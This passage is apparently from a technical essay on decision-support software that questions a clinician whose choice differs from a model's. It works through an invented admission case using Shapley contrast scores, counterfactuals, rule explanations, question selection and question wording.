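where φ₀ is the expected output when the model knows nothing about the patient. LIME doesn't guarantee this. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind that have this property and two others. One of these is that if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, its attribution can't fall. They also found the weights for the copies with which LIME's own fitting procedure produces Shapley values. For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to weight × (value − average).

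The sum can mislead anyone who treats an attribution as the amount the output would change without the feature. Suppose that in a second admission model, low saturation alone adds 0.8 to the output and fast breathing alone adds 0.3, but together they add 1.7. Saturation contributes 0.8 if it is added first and 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4 if it is added second, so its attribution is the average, 1.1. Breathing rate contributes 0.3 if it is added first and 0.9 if it is added second, so its attribution is 0.6.

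The attributions are the same as before, but resetting the breathing rate in this second model removes 0.9 and brings the total to −0.1, which reverses the decision. In the first model, the same reset left the total at 0.2. The software therefore has to run the model again with the changed reading to find out whether a feature was decisive, because subtracting the attribution from the total can give the wrong answer.

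Designers also have to decide how to replace a feature's value when the software withholds it from the model. The software can draw replacement readings from past patients in general, or only from those who resemble this patient in the remaining features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two choices give the same attribution values only when the features are independent, which oxygen saturation and breathing rate are not. They conclude more broadly that every attribution method relies on assumptions.

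The software should therefore not mix explanation methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools in their work. All but one thought that the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. So if the hospital moves from LIME to SHAP, it needs to reset any rule such as "ask about any feature above 0.5".

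### Comparing the model's option with the expert's

With only two options, a feature that favours admission automatically counts against sending the patient home. With three or more, an explanation of the model's option alone can put the wrong feature first. Let m be the model's option and e the expert's. The contrast score for feature i is

dᵢ = φᵢ(m) − φᵢ(e),

where φᵢ(m) is the feature's attribution to the logarithm of m's probability and φᵢ(e) is the same for e. A positive score marks an opposing feature. If both sets of attributions are Shapley values, the scores add up to the disagreement itself:

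log(p_m / p_e) = d₀ + d₁ + … + d_M,

where p_m and p_e are the probabilities of the two options and d₀ is the difference between their baselines.

Suppose the hospital also has an observation unit where patients stay for a few hours. The model favours admission and the doctor chooses observation. The low saturation adds 0.9 to the score for admission and 0.8 to the score for observation, because it counts mainly against going home. Age adds 0.4 to the admission score and subtracts 0.2 from the observation score. An explanation of admission alone would list saturation first, but the contrast scores are 0.1 for saturation and 0.6 for age. The doctor probably chose observation because of the saturation, so a question about it would seem odd to them.

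With two options, log(p_m / p_e) is the log-odds, so the contrast scores are the attributions in the table. If the software computes attributions separately for the log-odds of admission and the log-odds of going home, the second set is the first with its signs reversed, and subtracting it doubles every number. The order of the features stays the same, but the total no longer matches the model's output.

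In log-odds, the same evidence adds the same amount whatever the patient's starting probability. The low saturation adds 1.1, which raises the invented patient's probability by 26 percentage points, from 0.43 to 0.69. For a patient already at 0.95, the same 1.1 would raise it by only about 3 points.

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, use almost the same score on an image classifier. They take the difference between the classifier's scores for two classes and divide it among visual patterns, which they call concepts. One concept that mattered a good deal for recognising beagles in general did much less to separate them from English foxhounds. Another beagle concept, less important overall, counted strongly in favour of "foxhound". Several concepts raised both class scores, as one would expect from evidence that the animal is some kind of hound.

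In a test of the scores on 202 pairs of classes, removing the highest-ranked concepts changed the difference between the two classes more than removing random concepts did. It also had more effect than removing the concepts ranked highest by general importance, but this advantage was clearest for concepts that favoured the alternative class. In a disagreement, the alternative class is the expert's option, so the evidence is weaker for features that speak against the expert.

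Explanation tools often have to guess which alternative to the model's output the user has in mind. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) suggests that a system could ask the user or explain the output against every alternative. When a doctor has already recorded a decision that differs from the model's, that decision is the alternative.

### Disagreements without an opposing feature

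The baseline d₀ belongs to no feature, but it can favour the model's option by itself. In a hospital that receives mostly very ill patients, the baseline might be 1.2, a probability of 0.77. If a patient's features all count slightly towards going home and together contribute −0.4, the total is 0.8, the same as for the invented patient, and the model disagrees with a doctor who sends this patient home. No feature explains the disagreement. The model favours admission because most patients there need it, and this patient's features don't count strongly enough towards going home to outweigh that.

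If the model prefers m, the sum of d₀ and the contrast scores is positive. If d₀ is zero or negative, at least one contrast score must therefore be positive, and that feature opposes the expert. If d₀ is positive, there may be no opposing feature. With a threshold other than 0.5, the comparison is with the threshold's log-odds instead of zero. A threshold of 0.25 has log-odds of −1.1. The invented patient's baseline of −0.4 is above that, so this hospital's model would admit even a patient whose features were all average.

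Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, build their explanations on a similar separation. For a hypothesis h, an alternative h′ and some evidence,

log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before it + weight of evidence.

The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the ratio between the evidence's probability under h and its probability under h′. If a fever doubles the odds of flu, its weight is log 2, however rare flu is. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues want explanations to show the prior odds (the odds before the evidence is considered) separately, because people, including experts, tend to neglect them. Some of the ten machine-learning practitioners who tested their tool struggled with the idea of prior probabilities. A busy doctor may also struggle with a question about the prior odds.

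The parallel with SHAP is loose. A SHAP baseline on this scale is the model's average log-odds over a reference group, which is not quite the log-odds of the group's admission rate. A Shapley value also describes the model's behaviour, whereas a weight of evidence describes how often a fact accompanies an outcome.

A designer could guarantee an opposing feature by using a reference group of only patients whom the model would send home. The baseline is then negative and at least one contrast score has to be positive. The attributions describe how this patient differs from those patients. But a reading that is ordinary in the hospital for the very ill could become an opposing feature, and the software would ask the doctor about it. It seems better to use past patients in general and have the software report when it finds no feature to ask about.

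### Searching for a counterfactual

A counterfactual search looks for the nearest version of the case on which the model's decision would have been different. If the invented patient's saturation had been 96%, it would have contributed −0.2 instead of 1.1. The total would have been −0.5, a probability of 0.38, and the decision would have been to send the patient home. In the logistic regression, 95% would have been enough to change the decision (a probability of 0.44), while 94% would have left the probability just above 0.5.

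Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, set out the method for people who want to understand or contest an automated decision. Given the case x and a target output y′, the search minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

over all altered cases x′. The first term penalises missing the target, and the software increases λ until the output is close enough. The second is the distance from the real case. They recommend adding up the changes in all features after dividing each by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that feature typically varies. Adding up absolute changes tends to give answers that alter only a few features, which is convenient for anyone who wants to ask about one.

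The choice of distance can change which feature the search returns for the same patient. Suppose the model's weight for breathing is 0.1 per breath and the average rate is 18. Resetting the rate to 18 was not enough to reverse the decision, but a rate of 15 would be. The search can therefore either raise the saturation by 4 points or lower the breathing rate by 9. If saturation typically varies by 2 points and breathing by 3 breaths, the distances are 2 and 3, and the search returns the saturation. If saturation typically varies by only 1 point, its distance becomes 4 and the search returns the breathing rate.

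Poor choices can also produce absurd answers. When Wachter and colleagues searched a model of law students' grades using an ordinary squared distance, the search gave students fractional and negative values for race, which the data recorded only as 0 or 1. It also changed their earlier grades much more readily than their exam scores, because grades have a smaller range. Rescaling the features and restricting race to 0 or 1 solved these problems. For a model of diabetes risk, they also kept each variable within the range of the training data.

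Later methods such as *GeCo* (2021) add explicit constraints so that the suggested changes are plausible for anyone and feasible for this person. Feasibility matters to a rejected loan applicant, who can't act on advice to be younger. It matters less when questioning an expert, because a doctor can be asked whether a patient's age mattered even though nobody can change it. For these questions, the software mainly needs the plausibility constraints, which prevent it from suggesting impossible values such as an oxygen saturation of 104%.

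A single counterfactual can also leave out an equally good one. Raising the saturation and slowing the breathing are equally small changes if we count the number of features changed. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proposes a type of explanation that joins all the closest changes with "or", whereas other methods stop at one change that works. For the invented patient, it would include both the saturation and the breathing rate, so the expert could be asked about either.

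Counterfactuals don't give the size or direction of the effect of features they don't change, so they would not show, for example, that the absence of fever supported the doctor. But they directly test whether a change reverses the decision, which an attribution can't do when features interact. A sensible design uses contrast scores to list the features that oppose the expert, then runs the model on altered copies of the case to see which of those features were decisive.

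### Rules

Other methods produce if–then rules, which are easier to read than a column of numbers. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) introduced one such method, LORE, in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*. LORE uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters artificial cases, to create neighbours of the real case. Half get the same output as the real case and half get the other one. LORE fits a small decision tree to these neighbours and follows the real case down the tree. The conditions on that path form the rule. The paths to the other output supply counterfactual rules, and LORE keeps those with the fewest conditions that the real case fails to meet.

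In their example, a 22-year-old without a job or a car applies for a loan of 10,000. The rule is that the model refuses applicants aged 25 or under who have no job and ask for more than 5,000. One counterfactual rule is that the model would grant the loan to someone over 25 who asked for 5,000 or less, and another is that it would grant the loan to someone with a clerk's job and a car.

Anchors gives only the first kind of rule. It searches for conditions that cover as many cases as possible while the model's output stays the same at least a chosen fraction of the time. For the logistic regression, one such rule is to admit any patient aged 70 or more with a saturation of 92% or less and a breathing rate of 22 or more. This holds whether or not the patient has a fever or a carer. The rule happens to include all three opposing features, but it doesn't show which matters most.

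That won't always work well, because a path through a decision tree can include conditions that favour the expert. One example is "no fever and saturation below 90%", where the cut-off for saturation depends on whether the patient has a fever. The rule doesn't show that the absence of fever counts against the model's decision. LORE's counterfactual rules are more useful here, since the conditions that the patient doesn't meet point to the opposing features.

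*Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (2018) trains a decision tree to separate one class, the foil, from all the others. It then finds a foil leaf near the leaf that contains the case, and lists the conditions on which the paths to the two leaves differ. Each choice of foil needs its own tree, so the answer to "Why A and not B?" can differ from the answer to "Why B and not A?" When the explanation is used to question an expert, the foil should be the expert's option.

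### When the expert gives reasons

So far the software has received only the doctor's decision. Suppose the doctor also writes down three reasons: the patient has no fever, has a carer at home, and crossed the room without getting breathless. The lack of fever and the carer also moved the model away from admission, so there is little to ask about either. The saturation, the breathing rate and the age all moved the model towards admission, and the doctor mentioned none of them, so they remain the candidates for a question.

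Doctors don't write down everything they consider, so they may have taken an unmentioned feature into account. They may leave out the saturation because it is so obvious on the chart. The list still helps to remove bad questions. If the doctor had written that 91% was normal for this patient, there would be no point in asking what part the low reading played, because the doctor would already have answered.

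The walk across the room is the reverse case, a reason that the doctor used and the model did not. If the hospital records such observations and the model gave this one almost no weight, the doctor and the model disagree about its importance. If the hospital doesn't record them, the model could not have used it, and the doctor's decision rests partly on separate evidence. That weakens the case for questioning the doctor, and it shows the people who maintain the model what its data lacks.

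Krishna and colleagues compare two explanations by the share of their k most important features that appear in both. The same measure could compare a model with a doctor. The model's three largest attributions are for saturation, the absence of fever and the breathing rate. Only the absence of fever is also among the doctor's three reasons, so the agreement is one third. The software can use this measure to detect when the doctor and the model have reached the same decision for different reasons.

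Overlap alone misses disagreements about which way a feature points. A doctor might cite the patient's age as a reason to go home, because older patients pick up infections on the ward, while the model counts it towards admission. Krishna and colleagues have a separate measure that also requires the signs of the features' contributions to match. Nineteen of the 25 data scientists they interviewed considered the direction of a feature's contribution critical.

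All this requires reasons in a form that software can match to features. Free text has to be interpreted, and the interpretation may be wrong. A checklist is easier to process, but reading "oxygen saturation" on it reminds the doctor of that feature, so the doctor's answers no longer show what they had considered before seeing the list.

### Showing a past case instead

The software can show the expert an earlier case that conflicts with the decision instead of naming a feature. *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) does this with CINCER, which extends skeptical learning. Like some earlier versions of skeptical learning, CINCER questions the expert when the gap between the model's probabilities for the two labels exceeds a threshold. The invented patient's gap of 0.38 is well above the threshold of 0.2 in the paper's experiments.

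CINCER then searches the training data for a counter-example. The ideal one is the past case whose removal, followed by retraining, would most increase the model's probability for the person's label. Retraining the model once for every past case would take far too long, so CINCER estimates the effect. It chooses the past case k that maximises

−∇ℓ(new case)ᵀ F⁻¹ ∇ℓ(case k).

Here ℓ is the model's error on a labelled case, and its gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which learning from that case would move the model's parameters. The Fisher information matrix F adjusts for how sensitive the model's output is to each parameter. The formula selects the past case that pushes the model most strongly away from the new label. CINCER searches only past cases that carry the label the model predicts, so that the person can see why the selected case conflicts with the new label.

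For the invented patient, this might be a 74-year-old with similar breathing and a saturation of 90% who was recorded as needing a bed. The doctor would then consider what makes today's patient different. In CINCER, the person checks both labels and can correct either or both, because the disagreement may come from a mistake in the model's own data.

Teso and colleagues tested CINCER on five standard datasets, including breast-cancer records and handwritten digits, after randomly mislabeling 20% of the training examples. CINCER corrected between 33% and 80% more labels than skeptical learning without counter-examples and a method that discarded the counter-example when the new label turned out to be right. It found about 75% of the wrong labels, compared with 50% for the other two methods, and only about 5% of its queries were about a pair in which both labels were correct.

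Roughly one in three of the corrected labels belonged to a past case. That is a good reason to show the expert where a suspicion comes from, since a doctor who is asked only about the saturation has no way to discover that an old record is wrong. But the wrong labels in these tests were random. If the labels reflect a bad habit that doctors share, the past cases will support the mistake.

The past case that influences the model most may also look nothing like the new one. Teso and colleagues note that outliers often have great influence, and suggest restricting the search to similar cases. When they chose the nearest past case instead, the resulting model was worse on every dataset they report. But they were trying to improve the model. A doctor deciding about one patient would probably learn more from a close match, even if correcting its label would barely improve the model.

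A past case also leaves the doctor to work out which difference between the patients matters. The 74-year-old may have needed a bed because of a fever, or because they had no carer. Attributions for both patients would help by showing which shared features moved the model towards admission in each case. Teso and colleagues mention adding such information to CINCER as a possible extension.

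## Choosing one question from several candidates

The low oxygen reading, the fast breathing and the patient's age all moved the model towards admission, and the software could ask the doctor about each. Software that asks about all three would be simpler to build than software that has to choose one.

### The cost of asking more than one

Haselager and colleagues accept that thinking "against" a person demands extra time and effort from that person, and they treat the right balance as an open research topic. The physicians in Laxar and colleagues' study spent roughly three minutes on each patient, so three questions at half a minute each would add about 50% to that time.

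Extra questions also weaken the ones that matter, through habituation: people respond less to something that keeps recurring. *Falsification machines in medical decision making* (van Eerdt, 2021), a Radboud bachelor's thesis that uses an earlier name for reflection machines, draws on a 2020 review by Sutton and colleagues to describe this effect in clinical software. When a system gives too many insignificant alerts, its users get used to them, begin to distrust its advice and use it less. That finding concerns alerts. Questions demand more of the reader, which could slow habituation or just annoy people sooner.

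Asking about every opposing feature lowers the share of questions that are useful. In the earlier example of an 85%-accurate expert and an 80%-accurate model, the expert is wrong in 12 of the 29 disagreements. Suppose each of the 12 mistakes comes from one overlooked feature, and each case has three opposing features. Asking about all three means 87 questions, of which 12 (14%) concern something the expert missed. Asking one question per case means 29 questions, and 41% of them are useful if the software always picks the right feature. If it picks the right one only half the time, the useful share is still 21%, but the software misses six of the 12 mistakes. Asking a single question is therefore worthwhile only if the selection is reasonably good.

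A single question can also cover more than one feature. A doctor who rechecks a low oxygen saturation will probably look at the breathing rate too, since both are signs of how well the lungs are working.

Doctors can become habituated to hearing the same question repeatedly, as well as to being asked too many questions. In winter, when a ward is full of breathless patients, the software could ask the same question about oxygen twenty times a week, and doctors would soon have a stock reply. When two candidates are nearly equal, the software could choose the one it has asked less often.

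### Criteria for choosing

The obvious criterion is the size of the contrast score, which puts the saturation well ahead of the breathing rate and the age.

A second test is whether the feature alone reverses the model's decision. At a threshold of 0.5, only the saturation does. When a feature passes this test, the doctor's answer is relevant to the whole disagreement. If 91% is this patient's normal level, little basis remains for the model's recommendation to admit. At a threshold of 0.25, no single feature passes, so the software has to choose by size instead.

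The choice should also be stable, meaning that small changes that shouldn't matter don't change which feature ranks first. LIME relies on random copies of the case, so the software can run it several times and keep only a feature that ranks first in nearly all the runs. Measurement error needs a separate check. Suppose the oximeter can be wrong by two percentage points and the nurse's count by two breaths. The saturation's contribution then lies between 0.6 and 1.6, and the breathing rate's between 0.4 and 0.8. If the count is right, the saturation stops ranking first only when its true value is about 93%. The disagreement is also fairly robust, because with a saturation of 93% and 22 breaths a minute, the model's probability falls to 0.52, which is still just enough to admit.

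A system can apply the same check to the expert. *A bi-directional adversarial explainability for decision support* (Goldberg, Pinsky and Galitsky, 2021) proposes a system that first analyses how stable the expert's decision is and looks for critical values in the data that support it. The system tries to explain the discrepancy only if the expert and the model still differ. *Formalization of Dialogue in the Decision Support System of Dr. Watson Type* (Goldberg and Sluchak, 2024) describes a related design, which guides the user towards a solution with questions based on the user's own input and the system's data. Suppose the invented doctor would admit this patient at a saturation of 90%. The reading is 91%, so the decision to send the patient home depends on a single percentage point, less than the oximeter's error, and the saturation is a good thing to ask about. If the doctor would admit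 only below 85%, a question about the 91% reading is unlikely to change the decision.

None of this shows whether the doctor has already considered the feature, so the opposing feature with the largest contrast can be a poor choice to ask about. The features that move a model most are often the ones that every doctor checks. The spine specialists who tried Fischer and colleagues' prototype complained of roughly this. Suppose the ward's screen shows low saturations in red, so doctors miss them 2% of the time, while the breathing rate is in the nursing notes and they miss it 15% of the time. Multiplying the contrast by the chance of an oversight gives 0.02 for the saturation and 0.09 for the breathing rate, so the breathing rate is the better feature to ask about. This product is a crude measure, because a doctor who notices a feature may not give it the weight the model does.

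Software can estimate the chance that the doctor overlooked a reading from the reasons the doctor wrote down, or from whether the doctor opened the page that shows it. Someone who cares more about keeping the doctor engaged than about correcting mistakes can give this criterion less weight, because a doctor can also usefully explain a judgment about a reading they saw.

Finally, the expert must be able to answer the question. The doctor can repeat the oxygen measurement, find out what is normal for this patient, or count the breaths again. Nobody needs to check the patient's age, although the doctor can say how it affected the decision. Some models use features that mean nothing to a clinician, such as a billing code or a score computed by another program. A question about one of those would waste the doctor's time even if the feature had the largest contrast.

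| Candidate | Contrast score | Reverses the decision alone (threshold 0.5) | Contribution allowing for measurement error | What the doctor can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation 91% | 1.1 | Yes | 0.6 to 1.6 | A repeat reading, the patient's usual level |
| Breathing rate 24 | 0.6 | No | 0.4 to 0.8 | A second count |
| Age 71 | 0.5 | No | 0.5 | Nothing new |

It seems safer to use some criteria as filters than to combine them all into one weighted score, because there is little basis for choosing the weights. The software first removes candidates that the doctor can't answer or has already dealt with, then those whose place in the ranking is unstable. If no candidates remain, it doesn't ask a question. Otherwise, it gives priority to features that reverse the decision on their own, and then to the largest contrast, unless there is good evidence about which readings doctors overlook.

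For the invented patient, assume that both readings are on the same page and neither is mentioned in the doctor's notes. Nothing then suggests that the doctor is more likely to have missed the breathing rate than the saturation, so the software selects the question about the saturation.

### The 2022 prototype

The Radboud group's 2022 prototype selected its question without a trained model or a local explanation. Its builders wrote four multiple-choice cases, each with four answers. A fifth-year medical student helped with the two medical cases. In one, a patient was losing weight involuntarily, and the options were colon cancer, depression, an overactive thyroid and type 2 diabetes. In the other, a patient had a cough, which could come from lung cancer, an upper airway infection, acid reflux or the blood-pressure drug lisinopril. A third-year law student helped simplify two real Dutch cases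 for the legal questions. One involved a shooting and a claim of self-defence. In the other, a group threw a tile from a viaduct onto a car and killed the driver.

The user read the case and saw a simulated decision-support system's answer. After choosing an answer, the user got one question and a chance to change that answer. This differs from the procedure described here, in which the expert decides before seeing any output. The prototype also responded to every decision, whether or not the user had followed the system.

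Its knowledge was a table with a row for each solution and a column for each feature. A positive value meant that the feature goes with the solution, a negative value that it does not, and zero that nobody knew. Several modules used the table to propose questions, each with a score for confidence in the user's answer. The lower the confidence, the stronger the claim of that question to be asked. The builders illustrate the modules with a child who has abdominal pain and a general practitioner who settles on winter flu:

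- The uninformed control always asks "Are you sure?"
- The informed control asks about some fact relevant to the case, such as whether the child is teething, without working out what is wrong with the diagnosis.
- The correctness module compares the user's answer with the decision-support system's. If the system relied on the situation at school and the practitioner on eating habits, it asks about that difference.
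- The consistency module compares the answer with the facts of the case. Flu fits badly with the absence of fever, so it asks about the fever.
- The differential module looks for an alternative diagnosis. It might ask about bruises, in case somebody is abusing the child.

The two controls test whether the other modules add anything. If a question that required no analysis does just as well, the analysis isn't worth building.

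### How the prototype scored a question

The scoring starts from a similarity between two lists of feature values, a and b:

similarity = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

where n is the number of features compared. A known absence in the case description counts as a value between −1 and 0, so two values can be as much as 2 apart. To keep the similarity between 0 and 1, the prototype halves the total distance.

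Suppose flu has a value of 0.8 for fever and 0.5 for abdominal pain in the table. The case description has −1 for fever, because the child has none, and 0.6 for abdominal pain. The distances are 1.8 and 0.1. Halving their sum and dividing by the number of features, two, gives 0.475. The similarity is 1 − 0.475 = 0.525, which the prototype treats as 52.5% confidence in the diagnosis of flu. Fever accounts for nearly all the distance, so it is the feature to ask about. A multiplier for each feature makes features with larger differences more likely to be chosen.

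The builders preferred an asymmetric version, because it let them experiment with different ways of combining the modules. It counts only features whose value in list a is known, meaning not zero:

similarity of a to b = 1 − (1/2n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|, over the features with aᵢ ≠ 0.

The example could have a third feature, trouble at school, with a value of 0.7 in the case description and zero for flu. If flu is list a, the calculation leaves this feature out and the similarity is still 0.525. The fact that best suggests another explanation for the pain then can't become a question. If the case description is list a, the three distances add up to 2.6 and the similarity is 0.567. Confidence in flu rises even though the added fact points away from flu, because the score is an average and a distance of 0.7 is smaller than the average of the other two. Contrast scores avoid this problem because they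 are added, not averaged, so an opposing feature always counts against the expert's option by its full amount.

### What the prototype's evaluation found

The builders did not know how strongly each feature is associated with each solution, so they kept only the pattern of known relations and drew the strengths at random between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. They did this 50 times for each case and averaged the results.

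Their main test was whether a module's confidence in the user's answer fell below 25%, the chance of guessing right among four options. Above that, they considered "Are you sure?" the better question. About nine tenths of the consistency module's scores were below the threshold, compared with about a fifth of the correctness module's. The differential module had the same result as the correctness module because these tests gave it the decision-support system's answer instead of having it find its own alternative. Combining the correctness and consistency modules gave results between those of the two modules alone.

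The builders also wanted the question to depend on the user's answer. With four possible answers, a module can produce up to four different questions for a case. The correctness module produced two to four, and the consistency module produced four only in the viaduct case. This check is useful, but it only compares questions within a single case, and doctors may get bored with the questions over many cases.

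*Falsification Machines* (2021), a Radboud thesis that takes the same modular approach, also got its most promising results by comparing the user's solution with the case description. There are two reasons to be careful with these results.

One problem is that the threshold compares confidence with the chance of guessing right, and the two have no particular connection. A confidence of 25% here means that the average distance is three quarters of the maximum. In the flu example, the absence of fever is a serious objection to the diagnosis, yet the confidence is 52.5%, far above the threshold. Unless the multiplier lowered it enough, the rule would favour "Are you sure?" over a question about the fever.

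The other is that the builders wrote each case so that all four answers were plausible. Whichever answer the user picked, the text also contained facts that fit the other three, and these lowered the consistency module's confidence. The builders acknowledge this and think real cases may have the same problem. The nine tenths is thus partly a result of how they wrote the cases, and a module that flags nearly every answer gives little help in deciding which ones to question.

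The evaluation could not show whether the questions were good, because the cases had no correct answers and nobody could check whether a question pointed to a mistake. The builders made the table by hand from their own case descriptions, adding information from Dutch health websites where needed, and no users took part in these tests. In a separate pilot with 20 participants, the builders saw no clear trend in how much control people felt they had over their decisions. The prototype does show that software can produce a ranked list of relevant questions from very little data, which is most of what its builders claim.

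The correctness module has a weakness that better data would not fix. It treats the decision-support system's answer as close to the truth, on the grounds that regulators would not otherwise allow such a system in healthcare. In the test cases, however, the builders picked that answer arbitrarily. When the user agrees with the system, the distance is zero, the confidence is 100% and the module produces no question. The consistency module still works, because a diagnosis of flu without fever is odd no matter who proposed it.

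A trained model can replace the handmade table in both comparisons. The contrast scores take the place of the correctness module. For the consistency module, the software can look for features with a negative attribution to the expert's own option, even when the expert and the model agree. The two methods can list different features when there are more than two options. In the earlier example with an observation unit, suppose the low saturation had added 1.2 to the score for admission instead of 0.9, with everything else unchanged. Its contrast score against the doctor's choice of observation would then be 0.4, but it would still support observation by 0.8, so only the age would appear on both lists.

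### Questions about missing evidence

The prototype could ask only about features in its table. For their back-pain system, Haselager and colleagues proposed three sources that offer a wider choice: the strongest evidence for the alternative, the weakest evidence for the decision, and missing evidence. They planned to rank the evidence by information gain, the amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty.

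Their back-pain patient shows why the wider choice matters. His pain spread to both legs after 500 metres of walking and went away with rest. He tended to lean forward, and walking downhill was worse than walking uphill. These symptoms were strong evidence for the alternative diagnosis, spinal stenosis. The missing evidence was the scan that later confirmed it. A local explanation could have included the walking symptoms only if the prediction tool had recorded them.

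A feature that adds only a little support for the doctor's decision can still be worth asking about if much of the doctor's plan depends on it. For the invented patient, the carer has the smallest attribution of the features that favour going home, at −0.3. That number reflects what happened to earlier patients with carers, but the doctor may be relying on this particular carer to watch the patient overnight and bring them back if they get worse. That plan fails if the carer is going away tomorrow.

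As an example of missing evidence, suppose nobody has measured the patient's saturation after a short walk. Suppose also that saturation drops in 80% of patients who need a bed and in 30% of those who don't, and that the model's pre-test probability of 0.69 that this patient needs a bed is correct. That probability rises to 0.86 if saturation drops and falls to 0.39 if it holds steady.

Information gain is the uncertainty before the test minus the average uncertainty after it. For a yes-or-no matter with probability p, the uncertainty is

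H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is measured in bits and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. Here H(0.69) is 0.89. The saturation would drop in 64.5% of patients with this probability and hold steady in 35.5%, so the gain is

0.89 − (0.645 × 0.60 + 0.355 × 0.96) = 0.17 bits.

Ranking questions by information gain alone would be a mistake. A steady saturation makes the outcome more uncertain, but with a threshold of 0.5 it is the result that would reverse the model's decision and support the doctor's. With a threshold of 0.25, the information gain is still 0.17 bits, but both results leave the probability high enough to admit, so neither would change the model's decision. It would be better to check first whether any likely result could change the decision, which applies the reversal criterion to a fact that nobody has yet.

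Such a question also takes more effort than one about the chart, because the doctor has to do something to answer it. A walk down the corridor takes a few minutes and seems worth it when the doctor and the model disagree. A scan could take all afternoon, so suggesting one would require a much better reason. The software would also need information about which tests exist and what their results usually mean, which a local explanation can't provide if the model never used those tests.

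## Wording the question

The software has picked the oxygen saturation to ask about. It could ask the doctor whether they noticed the reading, how they interpreted it, what reading would have changed their mind, or whether 91% is normal for this patient. Each wording gets a different kind of answer, and some wordings reveal what the model would have done.

### A taxonomy of questions

To help designers explain models to users, Vera Liao and colleagues compiled a bank of more than 50 questions that people ask about a model and matched them to explanation methods. Someone who asks "Why this prediction?" should get attributions, and someone who asks for the smallest change that would produce a different prediction should get a counterfactual.

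In their 2025 taxonomy, Fischer and colleagues reverse this matching. The software starts with the attributions, and the person has to answer a question such as "How relevant is the oxygen reading?" An attribution can show that the reading influenced the model's decision, but only someone who knows the patient can judge whether it should have.

To choose the subjects of the questions, Fischer and colleagues combined the question bank with a classification for teachers who use Socratic questioning, which means drawing out a student's reasoning by asking questions. This gave them ten types. They also used Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of mental tasks that educators use, to argue that a question should make people analyse, evaluate or create something. "What was the patient's saturation?" doesn't do this, because the doctor can answer it by reading the chart.

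The table lists the ten types with the information that Fischer and colleagues suggest for each. The examples are for the invented patient.

| Type | What can supply it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Case information | The patient's record | When did the nurse take the 91% reading? |
| Relevance of data | Attributions | How relevant is the oxygen reading here? |
| Dataset | Training data and its documentation | Does it matter that few past patients had a carer? |
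| Causal structure | Attributions, counterfactuals | Does a need for admission follow from a saturation of 91%? |
| Alternatives | Counterfactuals, clinical context | What would speak for a few hours of observation? |
| The expert's assumptions | General questions, the expert's confidence | What are you taking for granted about tonight? |
| Stakeholder preferences | General questions, the patient's values | Does the patient want to go home? |
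| Consequences | Known limitations of the model | What happens if the breathing gets worse overnight? |
| Possible changes | Counterfactuals, altered copies of the case | Could treatment improve the breathing before the patient leaves? |
| Model behaviour | Decision boundaries, counterfactuals | Would you decide the same if the patient were five years older? |

A local explanation can help with five of these types of question. Attributions can help with questions about relevance and causal structure. Counterfactuals can help with questions about causal structure, alternatives, possible changes and the model's behaviour. A decision boundary, the point at which the model's decision flips, is useful mainly for questions about the model's behaviour. If the boundary is at age 50 and the patient is 48, the software can ask whether two years should matter so much. The other five types need the record,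 the training data, or knowledge that only the doctor and the patient have.

So far, little evidence supports the taxonomy. Fischer and colleagues showed it to an orthopaedic surgeon and an orthopaedics researcher, who saw no obvious gaps, and discussed it with three education researchers. One of the two medical experts pointed out that it is hard to ask about facts the dataset doesn't contain. One remedy Fischer and colleagues suggest is to write such questions in advance, such as whether the doctor considered a factor that affects the outcome but is not an input to the model.

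The taxonomy is also for people who can see a recommendation. One of its sample questions is how the machine's recommendation compares with the physician's assumptions, which makes no sense to a doctor who hasn't seen the recommendation. The causal question in the table is worse because it reveals that the model would admit the patient. When the expert decides first, the software has to reword such questions to be about the expert's own decision.

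### One question in several forms

"What part did the low oxygen reading play in your decision?" lets the doctor answer that it played none, that it worried them but other things mattered more, or that 91% is normal for this patient. The question is fairly neutral, but "low" is already a judgment. It is better to ask "What part did the oxygen saturation of 91% play in your decision?" because this leaves the judgment to the doctor and immediately alerts a doctor who misread the figure as 97%.

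"Did you consider the oxygen reading?" is shorter and worse. Nearly every doctor will say yes, including one who only glanced at it.

A leading version would be "Why are you sending this patient home despite the low oxygen reading?" This wording assumes that the reading counts against going home, so the doctor must defend the decision or give in. The doctor can also guess what the model recommends. In the 2025 taxonomy, Fischer and colleagues warn that a question can steer someone towards an undesirable decision. Stronger steering should make doctors change more decisions, which might appeal to a designer who only wants to correct mistakes, but the steering would be just as strong when the doctor was right.

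The counterfactual form is easy to get wrong because the model's counterfactual moves the case towards the expert's decision, and a question for the expert has to move it the other way. The model would have sent the patient home at a saturation of 95%, while the doctor is sending them home at 91%. The question for the doctor is "At what saturation would you have admitted this patient?" Asking whether they would have sent the patient home at 95% is uninformative, because they are already doing so at 91%.

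The answer gives the doctor's own limit, which the software can compare with the 91% and the oximeter's error. The question "Would you still send them home at 88%?" is easier to answer, but the doctor may take the number as a hint about where the danger starts.

A question about missing information could be "What is this patient's usual oxygen saturation?" The doctor can answer with a fact instead of defending their decision, and can look it up if they don't know it. If the patient has had readings of 91% for years, most of the disagreement may disappear. But the wording suggests that the low reading could be normal for this patient, and a hurried doctor could reply "probably about the same" without checking. "What was the saturation at the last visit?" is harder to answer with a guess.

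The wording "What would make you change your mind?" reveals the least to the expert and can be asked without a model. But a doctor who has overlooked the oxygen reading is unlikely to mention it in the answer.

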